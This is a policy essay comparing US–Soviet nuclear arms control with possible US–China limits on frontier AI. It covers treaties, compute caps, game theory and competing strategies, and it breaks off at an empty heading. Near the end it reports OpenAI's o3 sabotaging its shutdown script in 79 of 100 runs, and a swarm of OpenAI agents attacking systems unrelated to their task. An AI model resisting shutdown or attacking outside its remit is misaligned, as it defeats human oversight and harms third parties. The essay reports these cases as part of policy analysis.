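# What US–Soviet arms control implies for negotiated limits between AI powers

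## What the two powers agreed on nuclear arms, and what a limit on AI would be

Between 1963 and 2010, the United States signed a series of agreements with the Soviet Union, and after 1991 with Russia, that restricted their nuclear weapons but left each side with enough warheads to destroy the other. Officials and scholars now look to that record for guidance on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which American and Chinese companies are competing to build. Fear of catastrophic risk put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). If the American and Chinese governments tried to negotiate a limit, the nuclear treaties would be the obvious precedent, though people who have studied them disagree about what kind of precedent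 they are.

### Strategic weapons and the first strike

Strategic weapons are the long-range missiles and bombers that can hit the other power's homeland with nuclear warheads. The missiles sit mostly in underground silos or in submarines. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy so many of the other power's strategic weapons that it cannot retaliate in kind. A second-strike force consists of the weapons that would survive such an attack and could still be used to retaliate.

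Much of the treaty record follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of them. The remaining 100 could still ruin the attacker's cities, so the attack makes no sense. But if the attacker also has 200 working interceptors, those 100 warheads may not get through, and striking first starts to look like a way to win. This is why the anti-ballistic missile (ABM), a purely defensive weapon, could alarm the other side as much as an offensive one.

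Putting several warheads on one missile, each aimed at its own target (a MIRV), has a similar effect. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. With one warhead per missile, an attacker who fired everything would destroy at most 50 silos and have no missiles left. With ten warheads per missile, the attacker could threaten all 100 silos with 20 missiles and keep 80 in reserve. Both developments upset strategic stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first or by racing to build more.

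Arms control is an agreement between rivals to limit the number, type, testing or use of weapons. It differs from disarmament, which aims to get rid of them. The rivalry continues under arms control, so Masters and Baumgartner's *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Arms Control* describes the agreements as a way for the two sides to manage their competition and lower the risk of nuclear war.

### The agreements

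| Agreement | Signed | What it limited |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline Agreement | 1963 | No weapons; it set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons to further states |
| ABM Treaty | 1972 | Interceptors against strategic missiles: 200, later 100, on each side |
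| Interim Agreement (part of SALT I) | 1972 | Launchers for land-based and submarine-based strategic missiles; no new silos |
| SALT II | 1979 | Strategic missile launchers and heavy bombers, under an equal ceiling; it never entered into force |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, which both sides destroyed |
| START I | 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers for each side |
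| New START | 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads and 800 launchers and bombers for each side |

The 1972 terms come from the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, and the figures for the New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) come from the Nuclear Museum.

The nine agreements, spread over 47 years, differ in kind and do not form a steady tightening. The test ban left both countries free to build as many warheads as they liked and to keep testing them underground. The NPT mainly restrained other states. The two powers did not limit the numbers of their own strategic weapons until 1972, when the Interim Agreement capped launchers but still let either side add warheads to the missiles it already had. START I capped warheads as well. The limits were not permanent. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, as the Arms Control Association notes, and New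 START has since expired.

The choice of what to count was partly practical, because each government needed verification, or ways to judge whether the other was keeping the agreement. In the 1970s each relied on national technical means, its own satellites and sensors, which work without anyone entering the other country's territory. A satellite can photograph a silo, but the image doesn't show how many warheads are on the missile inside.

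The hotline is the only agreement in the table that required neither side to give anything up. It was one of many confidence-building measures, which lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting capability. The Federation of American Scientists' catalogue *Arms Control Agreements* puts the hotline under a separate heading of "risk reduction", together with agreements on incidents at sea, accidents and notice of missile launches. A 1971 agreement of this type set out procedures for preventing nuclear accidents and avoiding misunderstandings in a crisis, according to a list in the Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit*. Roughly, an agreement is a limit if a government that complies builds, tests or uses less of something than it otherwise would. Agreements that do not meet this test may still be worth having.

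### What a limit on AI could restrict

AI has no unit that corresponds to a missile. "Limiting AI" can mean at least five things, some much easier to measure than others.

Compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems, is the closest match to a missile silo. It is physical and expensive, and a deal could cap how many advanced chips each country installs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports the main argument for this approach, which comes from Sastry and colleagues (2024). They argue that because hardware is tangible and comes through a concentrated supply chain, governments have control over it that they lack over data or algorithms. They compare chips with uranium but also note differences. Chips give off no radiation, so they are harder to detect. And once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained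 system, others can copy and run the model without repeating the training.

A deal could instead cap the training run, the computation that produces a model. The size of a run is the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the share of that speed actually achieved, times the running time. As an illustration, take 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, working at 40% of full speed:

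100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second

At that rate a cluster reaches 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A treaty with that ceiling would allow the cluster but forbid a month-long run on it. So an inspector would have to know how the owner used the chips, which is harder than knowing where they are. The ceiling would also limit capability less over time, since better training methods get more capability out of the same number of operations.

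People's real worry is what AI models can do, and governments already measure some of these capabilities. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluates a model made by the Beijing company Z.ai. In one test, a model must build the most powerful attack it can from each of 41 known security flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 achieved 21% of the possible steps, and Mythos Preview, an American model, achieved 57%. A treaty could in principle forbid either side from releasing, or from possessing, a model that scores above a set threshold on such a test.

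Test scores depend on the set-up. In the same assessment, GLM-5.2 did 5–10% worse on the mathematics tests when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. A tester also needs a finished model, so a ceiling on capability takes effect only after someone has built what the treaty was meant to prevent. A cap on training runs applies earlier, but it is only a proxy for danger.

A limit could also cover particular military uses of AI. Scharre and Lamberth, whose 2022 work Hatz reviews, favour limits on specific, well-defined military capabilities that both sides want to limit and can check. In November 2026 Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This restricts what a commander may leave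 to a machine, but both countries can comply with it while building the most capable models they can.

Finally, the two sides could make a pacing deal, in which both slow or cap the development of frontier AI to gain time for work on safety and security. Pacing does not strictly require a deal with a rival. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) want American companies to pace themselves even if no agreement with China is possible, and they argue that we should estimate how far behind China would be if the Americans slowed down. They say part of China's capability comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), so a slower American frontier might slow China too. The nuclear treaties offer less help here because they mostly capped stocks of weapons,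 whereas a pacing deal would cap a rate. It would still need something to count, probably compute or training runs.

Negotiated limits of this kind would make sense for very little AI. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared the histories of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He concluded that an international structure like the nuclear one may suit AI that poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that others can monitor. He points to the internet as the model for AI that poses minimal risk, and thinks genetic engineering is a better guide for AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain. Today's frontier systems arguably fit the nuclear description during training, though a model whose weights are free to download fits it much less well.

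### Where frontier AI stands in December 2026

The strongest public AI models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The research group Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 has been American. On that index, the best Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, and this capability gap has ranged from four to 14 months. CAISI found similar gaps. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model it tested in April 2026, about eight months behind. It judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, roughly equal overall to an OpenAI model from about six months earlier, and in cyber skills to an Anthropic model from about four months earlier. These comparisons cover only models that outside testers could obtain, so they cannot show how far ahead a company's unreleased systems are.

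The American and Chinese AI industries are also structured differently. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones. Neither industry much resembles a Cold War missile programme, in which the state owned the weapons and could order its own forces to stop building them.

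No agreement between the two countries yet limits what either may build. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that, besides the rule on military decisions, they agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI. By the test above, the channel and the dialogue are confidence-building measures. The United States restricts the chips that China can buy, and Bessent named Nvidia's H200 as the most advanced one available under licence. But these export controls are unilateral, since Washington accepts no limit on its own compute in return.

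### What scholars have used the nuclear comparison for

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, has systematically reviewed the research comparing AI with nuclear weapons. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, pairing "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation". From their titles, abstracts and introductions, she selected works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, and she added others from their reference lists. She was left with 43 works after excluding those that mentioned the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendation about AI, or only argued for extending existing international law to particular AI applications.

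Hatz sorts these works into four problem areas. The first is the early years of a transformative technology, including the failed Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activity. The second is security and strategy between great powers. Under one proposal adapted from nuclear deterrence, each side could hold back the other's bid for AI dominance by threatening its AI infrastructure. The third is international institutions and agreements. The fourth is safety regulation within a country, where the works borrow from the rules for nuclear power plants.

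A nuclear weapon is a narrow military device that states developed, whereas AI is general-purpose software that is hard to detect and that private firms build and improve very quickly. The standard objection to comparing the two is that these differences are too great. Hatz accepts the differences but denies that they make the comparison useless. Her central finding is that writers use it for several purposes that do not depend on close similarity. It gives them concepts, such as deterrence and stability, for describing exactly how competition over AI differs from the nuclear kind. It also shows which policies are likely to fail, and it is useful to learn why a policy that worked for warheads would not work for software. Finally, it makes drastic proposals possible to discuss, since statesmen in the 1940s seriously considered handing the bomb to an international authority.

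This seems right, though her method favours the conclusion, because the 43 would not include a scholar who thought the nuclear comparison misleading and based no recommendations on it. The review also classifies the lessons authors have drawn without testing whether they got the history right. The treaties in the table are a fairly small part of what these authors study. Hatz cites ten works that discuss the International Atomic Energy Agency (the UN body that inspects civilian nuclear programmes) as a model for AI, and five on arms control agreements for military AI. These authors have paid less attention to the bargaining between two armed rivals, the part of the record closest to the American and Chinese situation.

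### Three readings and six disputed claims

People who apply the record of US–Soviet arms control to AI draw three main conclusions from it. Some think rivals can negotiate limits on AI in much the same way, because the superpowers limited nuclear arms without trusting each other. Others think the United States should negotiate from strength, and so should widen its lead in AI first. Sceptics argue that the treaties worked because governments could count and inspect missiles, and that neither is possible with AI.

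Six claims about history lie underneath the disagreement:

- that limits require rough parity, a balance in which neither side has a usable advantage even where the numbers differ;
- that rivals must share an idea of strategic stability before they can agree on numbers;
- that limits come only after both sides have built their arsenals;
- that treaties take too long to negotiate for a technology that changes within months;
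- that small agreements, such as the hotline and the test ban, open the way to larger ones;
- that leaders and their back channels, secret lines that bypass the official delegations, produce the breakthroughs.

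## The case that rivals can negotiate AI limits as they did nuclear ones

People who think AI limits are negotiable cite the US–Soviet agreements as their main evidence. They argue that the two governments did not need to trust each other, because each feared the same disaster and could see that the other did too. Sullivan (2026), who was Joe Biden's national security adviser, points out in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the superpowers managed this even "at the very height of the Cold War". Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact with Beijing likewise requires only that each side have enough confidence that the other is holding back too, and she proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. That confidence can come from inspections or from knowing what the other side stands to lose.

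### Kissinger and Allison's argument

The best-known version of this case is Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023). Kissinger had negotiated the 1972 agreements for Richard Nixon, and Allison is a Harvard political scientist who wrote a standard study of the Cuban missile crisis. They argue that even adversaries racing to build a weapon that could kill hundreds of millions "discovered islands of shared interests".

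Some of these interests appeared early, while each power was still trying to get ahead. Neither wanted fallout on its own citizens, so they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Neither wanted a war by mistake, so they agreed informally not to interfere with each other's surveillance. Neither wanted other states to get the bomb, which led to the non-proliferation regime. Kissinger and Allison consider that perhaps the most consequential result.

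They trace the deeper restraint to mutual vulnerability. In 1962 American intelligence estimated that even if the United States launched a successful first strike, the Soviet response might kill 62 million Americans. Both powers tried to escape this vulnerability, found they could not, and had to look for ways to compete without going to war.

Kissinger and Allison thought that the United States and China, as the only two AI superpowers, had only a short time to negotiate similar limits on AI. They wanted Biden and Xi to talk privately around the Asia-Pacific summit of November 2023. Each leader would explain how he judged the risks and what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses and to stop its companies from exporting risks. A group of scientists from both countries would then advise them, as in Track 2 talks, where experts meet without formally representing their governments.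 Formal negotiations would come later, as would an international agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

In "The Path to AI Arms Control" (2023), Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison rejected Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause, along with proposals to abolish AI or put it under a global authority. They said these proposals repeated nuclear-era ideas that failed because they required leading states to give up sovereignty. In their view, no great power has ever forgone a technology that a competitor might use to threaten its survival. Their essay therefore supports the case for agreements on the most dangerous uses of AI, but weakens the case for one to slow AI development.

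They also concede that AI differs from nuclear weapons in familiar ways: private companies drive it, it is hard to observe, and it advances fast. They add that competing companies are likely to give too little weight to national interests. In their view, the speed of AI's progress rules out long negotiations, because restraints have to come before machines begin to set their own objectives, which some experts in 2023 expected within five years.

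The point about speed complicates the historical comparison. The superpowers agreed to the large limits after years under the threat of mutual destruction, but Kissinger and Allison want restraint on AI before anyone has had a comparable experience. The early Cold War agreements are the better precedent, and most of them were modest.

Sullivan adds a difference that matters more for an argument from shared fear, which is that experts disagree about what AI will become. With nuclear weapons, he writes, "you basically knew what you were dealing with". Some experts expect AI to be a normal technology that will take decades to spread, while others expect superintelligence within a few years. Two governments cannot easily share a fear of something if they disagree about whether it can happen.

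Sullivan's own experience in office was mixed. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement took more than a year to negotiate, though few dangers seem easier for two governments to agree on. One obstacle was that Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, so China would reveal a difference with Russia by agreeing. Sullivan still counts the statement as proof that the United States and China can manage risks together while competing.

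### When restraint is the rational choice

Two law professors, Martin and Kelly (2026), go further than Kissinger and Allison. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they argue that mutual restraint in developing frontier AI is the rational choice for both states. The small game below shows what must be true for such a claim to hold. Its payoffs are invented for illustration. Higher is better, and the American payoff comes first.

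| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the United States and China each choose between racing to build AI and holding back. If China holds back, the United States gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. The United States does better by racing in both cases, and so does China, so both race and get 1 when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* models the nuclear arms race the same way. In its model, building weapons lowers a country's payoff by 1, and a country that gets them first can take 2 from its opponent.

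Now suppose that racing is dangerous even for the winner, who may lose control of what it has built. Let this cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2. If China restrains, the United States now does better by restraining as well, with 3 against 2. If China races, racing is still better, with 1 against 0. The right choice therefore depends on what China is likely to do. Call the probability that China restrains *p*:

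Restrain: 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p*

Race: 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

Racing and restraint are equally good choices for Washington when *p*, the probability that China restrains itself, is one half, and restraint is better when *p* is higher. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and an essay in Fortune (2026) argues that it describes global AI competition better than a race does. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while each can catch a rabbit alone. Hunting the stag together and hunting rabbits separately are both stable, so the hunters can get stuck with rabbits, the worse outcome, because each expects the other to hunt rabbits. Restraint does not require trust in this sense, because Washington would only have to think China more likely than not to restrain itself.

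The threshold for restraint stays the same if we count the danger to both countries, since an AI that escaped control would also harm the country that didn't race. If we subtract 2 from each country's payoff whenever either one races, racing alone is worth 2, restraining alone −2, and mutual racing −1, while mutual restraint stays at 3. Restraint is then better when 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) is greater than 2*p* − (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the other country restrains. This again means *p* above one half.

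Whether restraint is rational depends on how the danger of racing compares with the gain from winning. In the original table, winning alone is worth 1 point more than mutual restraint. If the danger subtracts more than 1 point from the payoff for racing, restraint can be rational. If it subtracts only half a point, racing alone is worth 3.5, which is still more than mutual restraint, and the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches much the same condition for a moratorium on superintelligence: the harm from an uncontrolled system must exceed the expected benefit of geopolitical supremacy.

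The case depends on this premise, and many people reject it. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but fear even more that the other will get it first. It argues that both race because everyone shares the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the prize. That follows if supremacy is valuable enough, or if each side is sure that the other will race anyway, because holding back would then not remove the danger. It doesn't follow if one side's restraint would make the catastrophe much less likely and the other side is probably willing to match it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) is also pessimistic. It starts from a one-off prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging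 each other.

Nobody has measured these payoffs, but *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) estimates the danger using simulations, and the results depend heavily on the assumptions. When both countries race at full speed, the simulated probability of a global catastrophe is 80%. A 12-month pause used for safety research lowers it to 27% if both countries pause and 29% if only the leader does, so a deal of that length adds very little. A mutual pause can last longer, however, because a leader pausing alone would let the follower overtake after 12 months. A 24-month mutual pause lowers the risk to 7% if the danger ends for everyone once the first country has come through its period of rapid AI progress, but only to 79% if the second country must still go through its own.

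### Why a prisoner's dilemma can still end in restraint

If the nuclear arms race was a prisoner's dilemma, one explanation for the treaties is that the two governments faced the same choice repeatedly. In the first table, racing always has the higher payoff in a single year. But over many years, each side could restrain itself as long as the other does and race for good once the other cheats. A government that cheats would then gain 1 in the first year (4 instead of 3) and lose 2 in every later year (1 instead of 3). A government does better by keeping the deal if it values each year's payoff at more than a third of the previous year's.

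*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds a similar mechanism in a model of competing AI firms, where the threat of a future race gives each firm a reason to slow down now. This fits the historical record. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that whether an agreement is legally binding has made little difference to its success. States mostly comply because they fear that others will respond to a violation with the same kind of violation. They cite a study by James Morrow of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which violations of the laws of war by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

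Reciprocity works only if the victim of cheating can still respond. The United States and the Soviet Union could, because their second-strike forces meant that a year or two of secret building would not decide the contest. In frontier AI, a few months of hidden progress might produce a permanent advantage, leaving the victim unable to punish the cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* therefore requires terms that deter a secret advance, and Martin and Kelly devote their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), to the claim that outsiders can verify and audit constraints on frontier AI.

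### Whether Beijing shares the fear

The argument depends on China seeing the danger too, and there is some evidence that it does. Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, describe a safety framework that Chinese authorities updated in September 2025. It includes warnings that AI could make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons easier to develop and might replicate itself beyond human control. Knight and Singer add that talk about these risks in China is still more common than concrete policy.

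China's official proposals for global AI governance are less like arms control. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 called for risk assessment, testing and common standards, mainly through the United Nations. The plan devoted much space to infrastructure, data and help for developing countries, and did not propose caps on Chinese or American compute or training runs. At the UN Security Council that September, China endorsed multilateral oversight, while the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected "centralized control and global governance". China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* notes that the two countries had held the opposite positions two years earlier.

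Some people in each country think the other's concern is a pretext. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that China knows it is behind in important areas and gains by slowing everyone else while it speeds up. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, are similarly wary of Chinese diplomacy at the UN. A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise, as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*. In the game's terms, these suspicions lower each side's estimate of *p*.

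The table also gives mutual restraint the same payoff, 3, for both players, but a freeze would leave China behind. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects Beijing to refuse any pacing deal that would keep it permanently in second place.

Scholars at Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at a Beijing university, suggest starting with the narrower danger of AI misuse by people who work for neither government. They call cyber attacks and biological weapons the logical first topics.

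### What advocates ask for now

Knight and Singer call for something close to this in an April 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, arguing that a dangerous model threatens both countries wherever it was made. They cite US government research in which standard techniques for getting round safety controls drew harmful responses from a DeepSeek model 94% of the time, against 8% for comparable American systems.

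Knight and Singer ask the two governments to cooperate on how to test models and build safeguards. The two sides would compare ways of organising red teams, the groups that try to break a model's safety controls. They would also discuss how to run laboratory studies of whether AI helps people make dangerous compounds, using harmless stand-ins. They would keep the specific attacks and the sensitive biology secret. Their talks on safeguards would cover tools that sit outside the model, such as content filters and restrictions on use, but not its inner workings.

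They want a narrow, stable channel for this that would survive quarrels over other matters. The first official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, failed, they argue, because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent diplomats concerned with foreign policy and chip controls. They think researchers close to government but outside it might do better, and that Britain's AI Security Institute could help keep the conversation going.

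The Cold War precedent is also narrow. American scientists told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon by keeping it inactive without the right code. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws the lesson that a country can make itself safer by making its competitor safer, but has to take care that the help does not also advance the competitor's capabilities.

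Knight and Singer say their programme does not mean slowing innovation, so it consists of confidence-building measures and contains no limits. The argument from shared fear is strongest here, because neither government gains much from letting a terrorist misuse a model, so neither has much temptation to cheat. Singer argues more generally in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* (2026) that the countries can cooperate without trust or consensus. He thinks a comprehensive treaty may be too ambitious, but warns that an agreement covering only today's common ground could become obsolete as the technology changes. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes agreements about AI in nuclear forces as more promising than agreements in other areas of AI.

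Others want much more. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for pacing frontier AI. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. A pacing deal would ask both countries to give up some of the prize, so it depends much more than smaller proposals do on the premise that the danger outweighs the prize.

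### The value of a treaty that changes nobody's plans

A standard objection to using the nuclear record this way is that the treaties merely wrote down what each side already meant to do, which would make them poor evidence that fear makes rivals hold back. The objection does not fit every agreement, since under the INF Treaty both countries destroyed missiles they had already built. It is stronger against the 1972 launcher limits, which left both sides free to add warheads.

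Even where the objection is correct, a treaty can be useful because it makes the other side predictable. Suppose Soviet planners intend to stop at 1,400 missiles, but American analysts can say only that the total in five years will be between 1,200 and 2,000. A cautious American government prepares for 2,000. If the two sides agree on a ceiling of 1,400 and Washington can check it, the Soviet plan stays the same, but the United States can prepare for 600 fewer missiles. Moscow in turn has less to worry about. Lamberth and Scharre credit formal agreements with a similar benefit, "clarifying expectations", although they think reciprocity is what restrains states.

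American and Chinese officials have a similar problem with AI, because neither can see the other's unreleased models. Thorbecke would call a dialogue successful if each side learned enough about the other's fears and precautions to keep suspicion from becoming "an excuse for reckless acceleration". A modest agreement could help with that even if it stopped no project, but it would have to make the threat itself more predictable. American planners could learn most of what they needed to know about the Soviet threat from a ceiling on missiles, whereas a count of Chinese chips would miss any improvement in training methods.

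## The case for widening the American lead before negotiating

People who want the United States to negotiate from strength doubt that China has enough reason to hold back on AI today. They think treaties reflect the balance of power between their signatories, so a country that wants restraint must first make racing unattractive to its rival. The usual tool is export controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* adds that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape the rules for it. Anthropic would also face weaker competition if Chinese companies had fewer chips.

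### What a lead could change

Suppose export controls cut China's payoff for racing in the earlier prisoner's dilemma by 2, because a race is harder to win with fewer chips. The American payoff is again listed first.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 1, −1 |

China now does better by showing restraint, whatever the United States does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if Washington also shows restraint, and 0 instead of −1 if Washington races. But the American payoffs have not changed, so Washington still races and gets 4, while China gets 0. The pressure has held China back without producing a treaty.

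The outcome changes if American leaders also fear the technology. If the danger cuts the American payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2, Washington prefers restraint as long as China restrains. China will, so both get 3, and Washington doesn't have to guess how likely China is to hold back. A lead can therefore make it unnecessary to trust the rival, provided the stronger country wants a limit for its own reasons.

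A lead could also allow the United States to slow its own AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that an extra year or two of safety work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a study of American technology controls, explains the implication for chips: if advanced AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can accept them only if China slows down as well.

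*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still wants both to coordinate with China on safety and to keep the controls. The Chinese response was hostile, as Stan's headline suggests. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, a Global Times article, Qi (2026) quotes experts who said that Americans who want to slow down and Americans who refuse to stop share the aim of containing China.

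### McGuire's strategy of pressure first

Chris McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, makes the most complete argument for building a lead before a deal. McGuire led policy on China and AI at Biden's National Security Council and was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia during Trump's first term.

McGuire accepts that the United States and China both want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, and that they will eventually have to cooperate to do it. But he thinks that Chinese leaders worry more about falling further behind the United States, and that they see safety talks as a way to get the technology they need to catch up. His main evidence is the 2024 meeting in Geneva, where the Chinese delegation complained about export controls. That was the only official meeting of its kind under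 Biden, so it is a small sample, but the complaint fits repeated statements by Chinese companies and leaders that the controls are the biggest constraint on their AI.

McGuire also notes that China has long refused substantive nuclear limits with the United States, and he considers its record of keeping other commitments poor. Leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. He adds that China has had no equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis to give its leaders a visceral fear of catastrophe.

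McGuire doesn't think the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons offers a way around this. He expects nuclear weapons to be the only military field in which both governments would give up the advantages of AI. Trump and Xi's November 2026 agreement on military AI is some evidence against that prediction, though its terms are loose enough that both sides may have given up little.

His conclusion is that no effective agreement is possible while China thinks it can catch up and does not fear reprisals for cheating. He sees three ways to change those conditions:

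1. Washington could loosen export controls and let China catch up, then hope that it keeps any agreement and does not turn its new capabilities against the United States.
2. Washington could apply "maximum pressure", closing the gaps in its export controls so that the American lead grows.
3. Washington could keep its current policy and wait for an AI disaster that frightens Beijing into putting safety first.

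McGuire rejects the first option because it would make American security depend on Chinese goodwill, and the third because it would make that security depend on a disaster. He thinks tighter export controls could widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. If Chinese leaders saw a large and growing gap and felt threatened by American AI, he thinks they would probably welcome talks that put even modest limits on the United States. He also expects them to comply with an agreement, because better American models would help Washington detect and punish violations. Until the lead has grown, he would allow a dialogue about safety, but only if it excluded export controls.

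McGuire explains in much more detail why China would sign an agreement than why the United States would. A government two years ahead has less reason to fear its rival and would give up more by stopping. It might still want a limit if its leaders feared their own companies' models, but then that fear would be the reason for the limit, and the lead would only help them obtain it.

Something like a very mild version of McGuire's third option has already happened. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task, in what Amodei calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. It helped persuade Amodei that the industry should slow down. But nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, so it was much smaller than the shock McGuire has in mind.

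### Whether a slowdown helps the country that is behind

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue against negotiating at all. They give two reasons why China favours international controls on AI. The first is that Beijing intends to cheat, with the law forcing American companies to obey a treaty while the Communist Party makes sure Chinese companies do not. The second is that a country that is behind gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up.

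Whether an agreed slowdown helps China catch up depends almost entirely on whether China cheats. Suppose China is eight months behind the United States at today's rate of progress. If both countries slow to half speed, China needs 16 months to reach the current American level, so its lag in calendar time doubles. If China cheats by keeping its current pace while the United States slows to half speed, China draws level with the United States after 16 months.

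Cheating can get easier during a pause. In the simulations in *Agreements Have a Clock*, computing power keeps growing while development stops, so a secret project needs less time to reach the frozen frontier. A follower six months behind takes 12 months to get there in the basic case, but only 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader. Deterring the follower with equal compute takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Inspectors have more time to catch a rival with fewer chips, which is a good argument for chip controls even for someone who wants a treaty.

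Dodge and Hochberg support their prediction of cheating with two historical cases, one of which is Germany's violation of the Versailles Treaty after the First World War. The other powers knew about the violation but lacked the will to act, which arguably supports McGuire's emphasis on fear of reprisal.

They also call Soviet compliance with arms control "extremely poor", which is too sweeping. The worst violation was a huge secret biological weapons programme, which the Soviet Union ran after signing the 1972 convention that banned such weapons but provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union also built a radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the ABM Treaty, as Moscow admitted in 1989. But it dismantled older launchers to stay within the 1972 missile limits, and it destroyed its intermediate-range missiles under the INF Treaty.

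Dodge and Hochberg want Washington to deny China and its allies chips, cloud access, software and skilled people as broadly as possible. They cite estimates that Western control over the key inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. Unlike McGuire, who would use the lead to get an agreement, they would rely on the lead instead of an agreement.

Dodge and Hochberg take the dangers from American models seriously, but denying chips to China does nothing about those dangers. One section, which they say the AI model Claude largely wrote, describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. They call it "incredibly important" to find a way to control the spread of such systems, yet they conclude that the United States should go as fast as it can. That conclusion makes sense only if losing to China is a much greater danger than the American models.

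### A threat in exchange for a mutual deal

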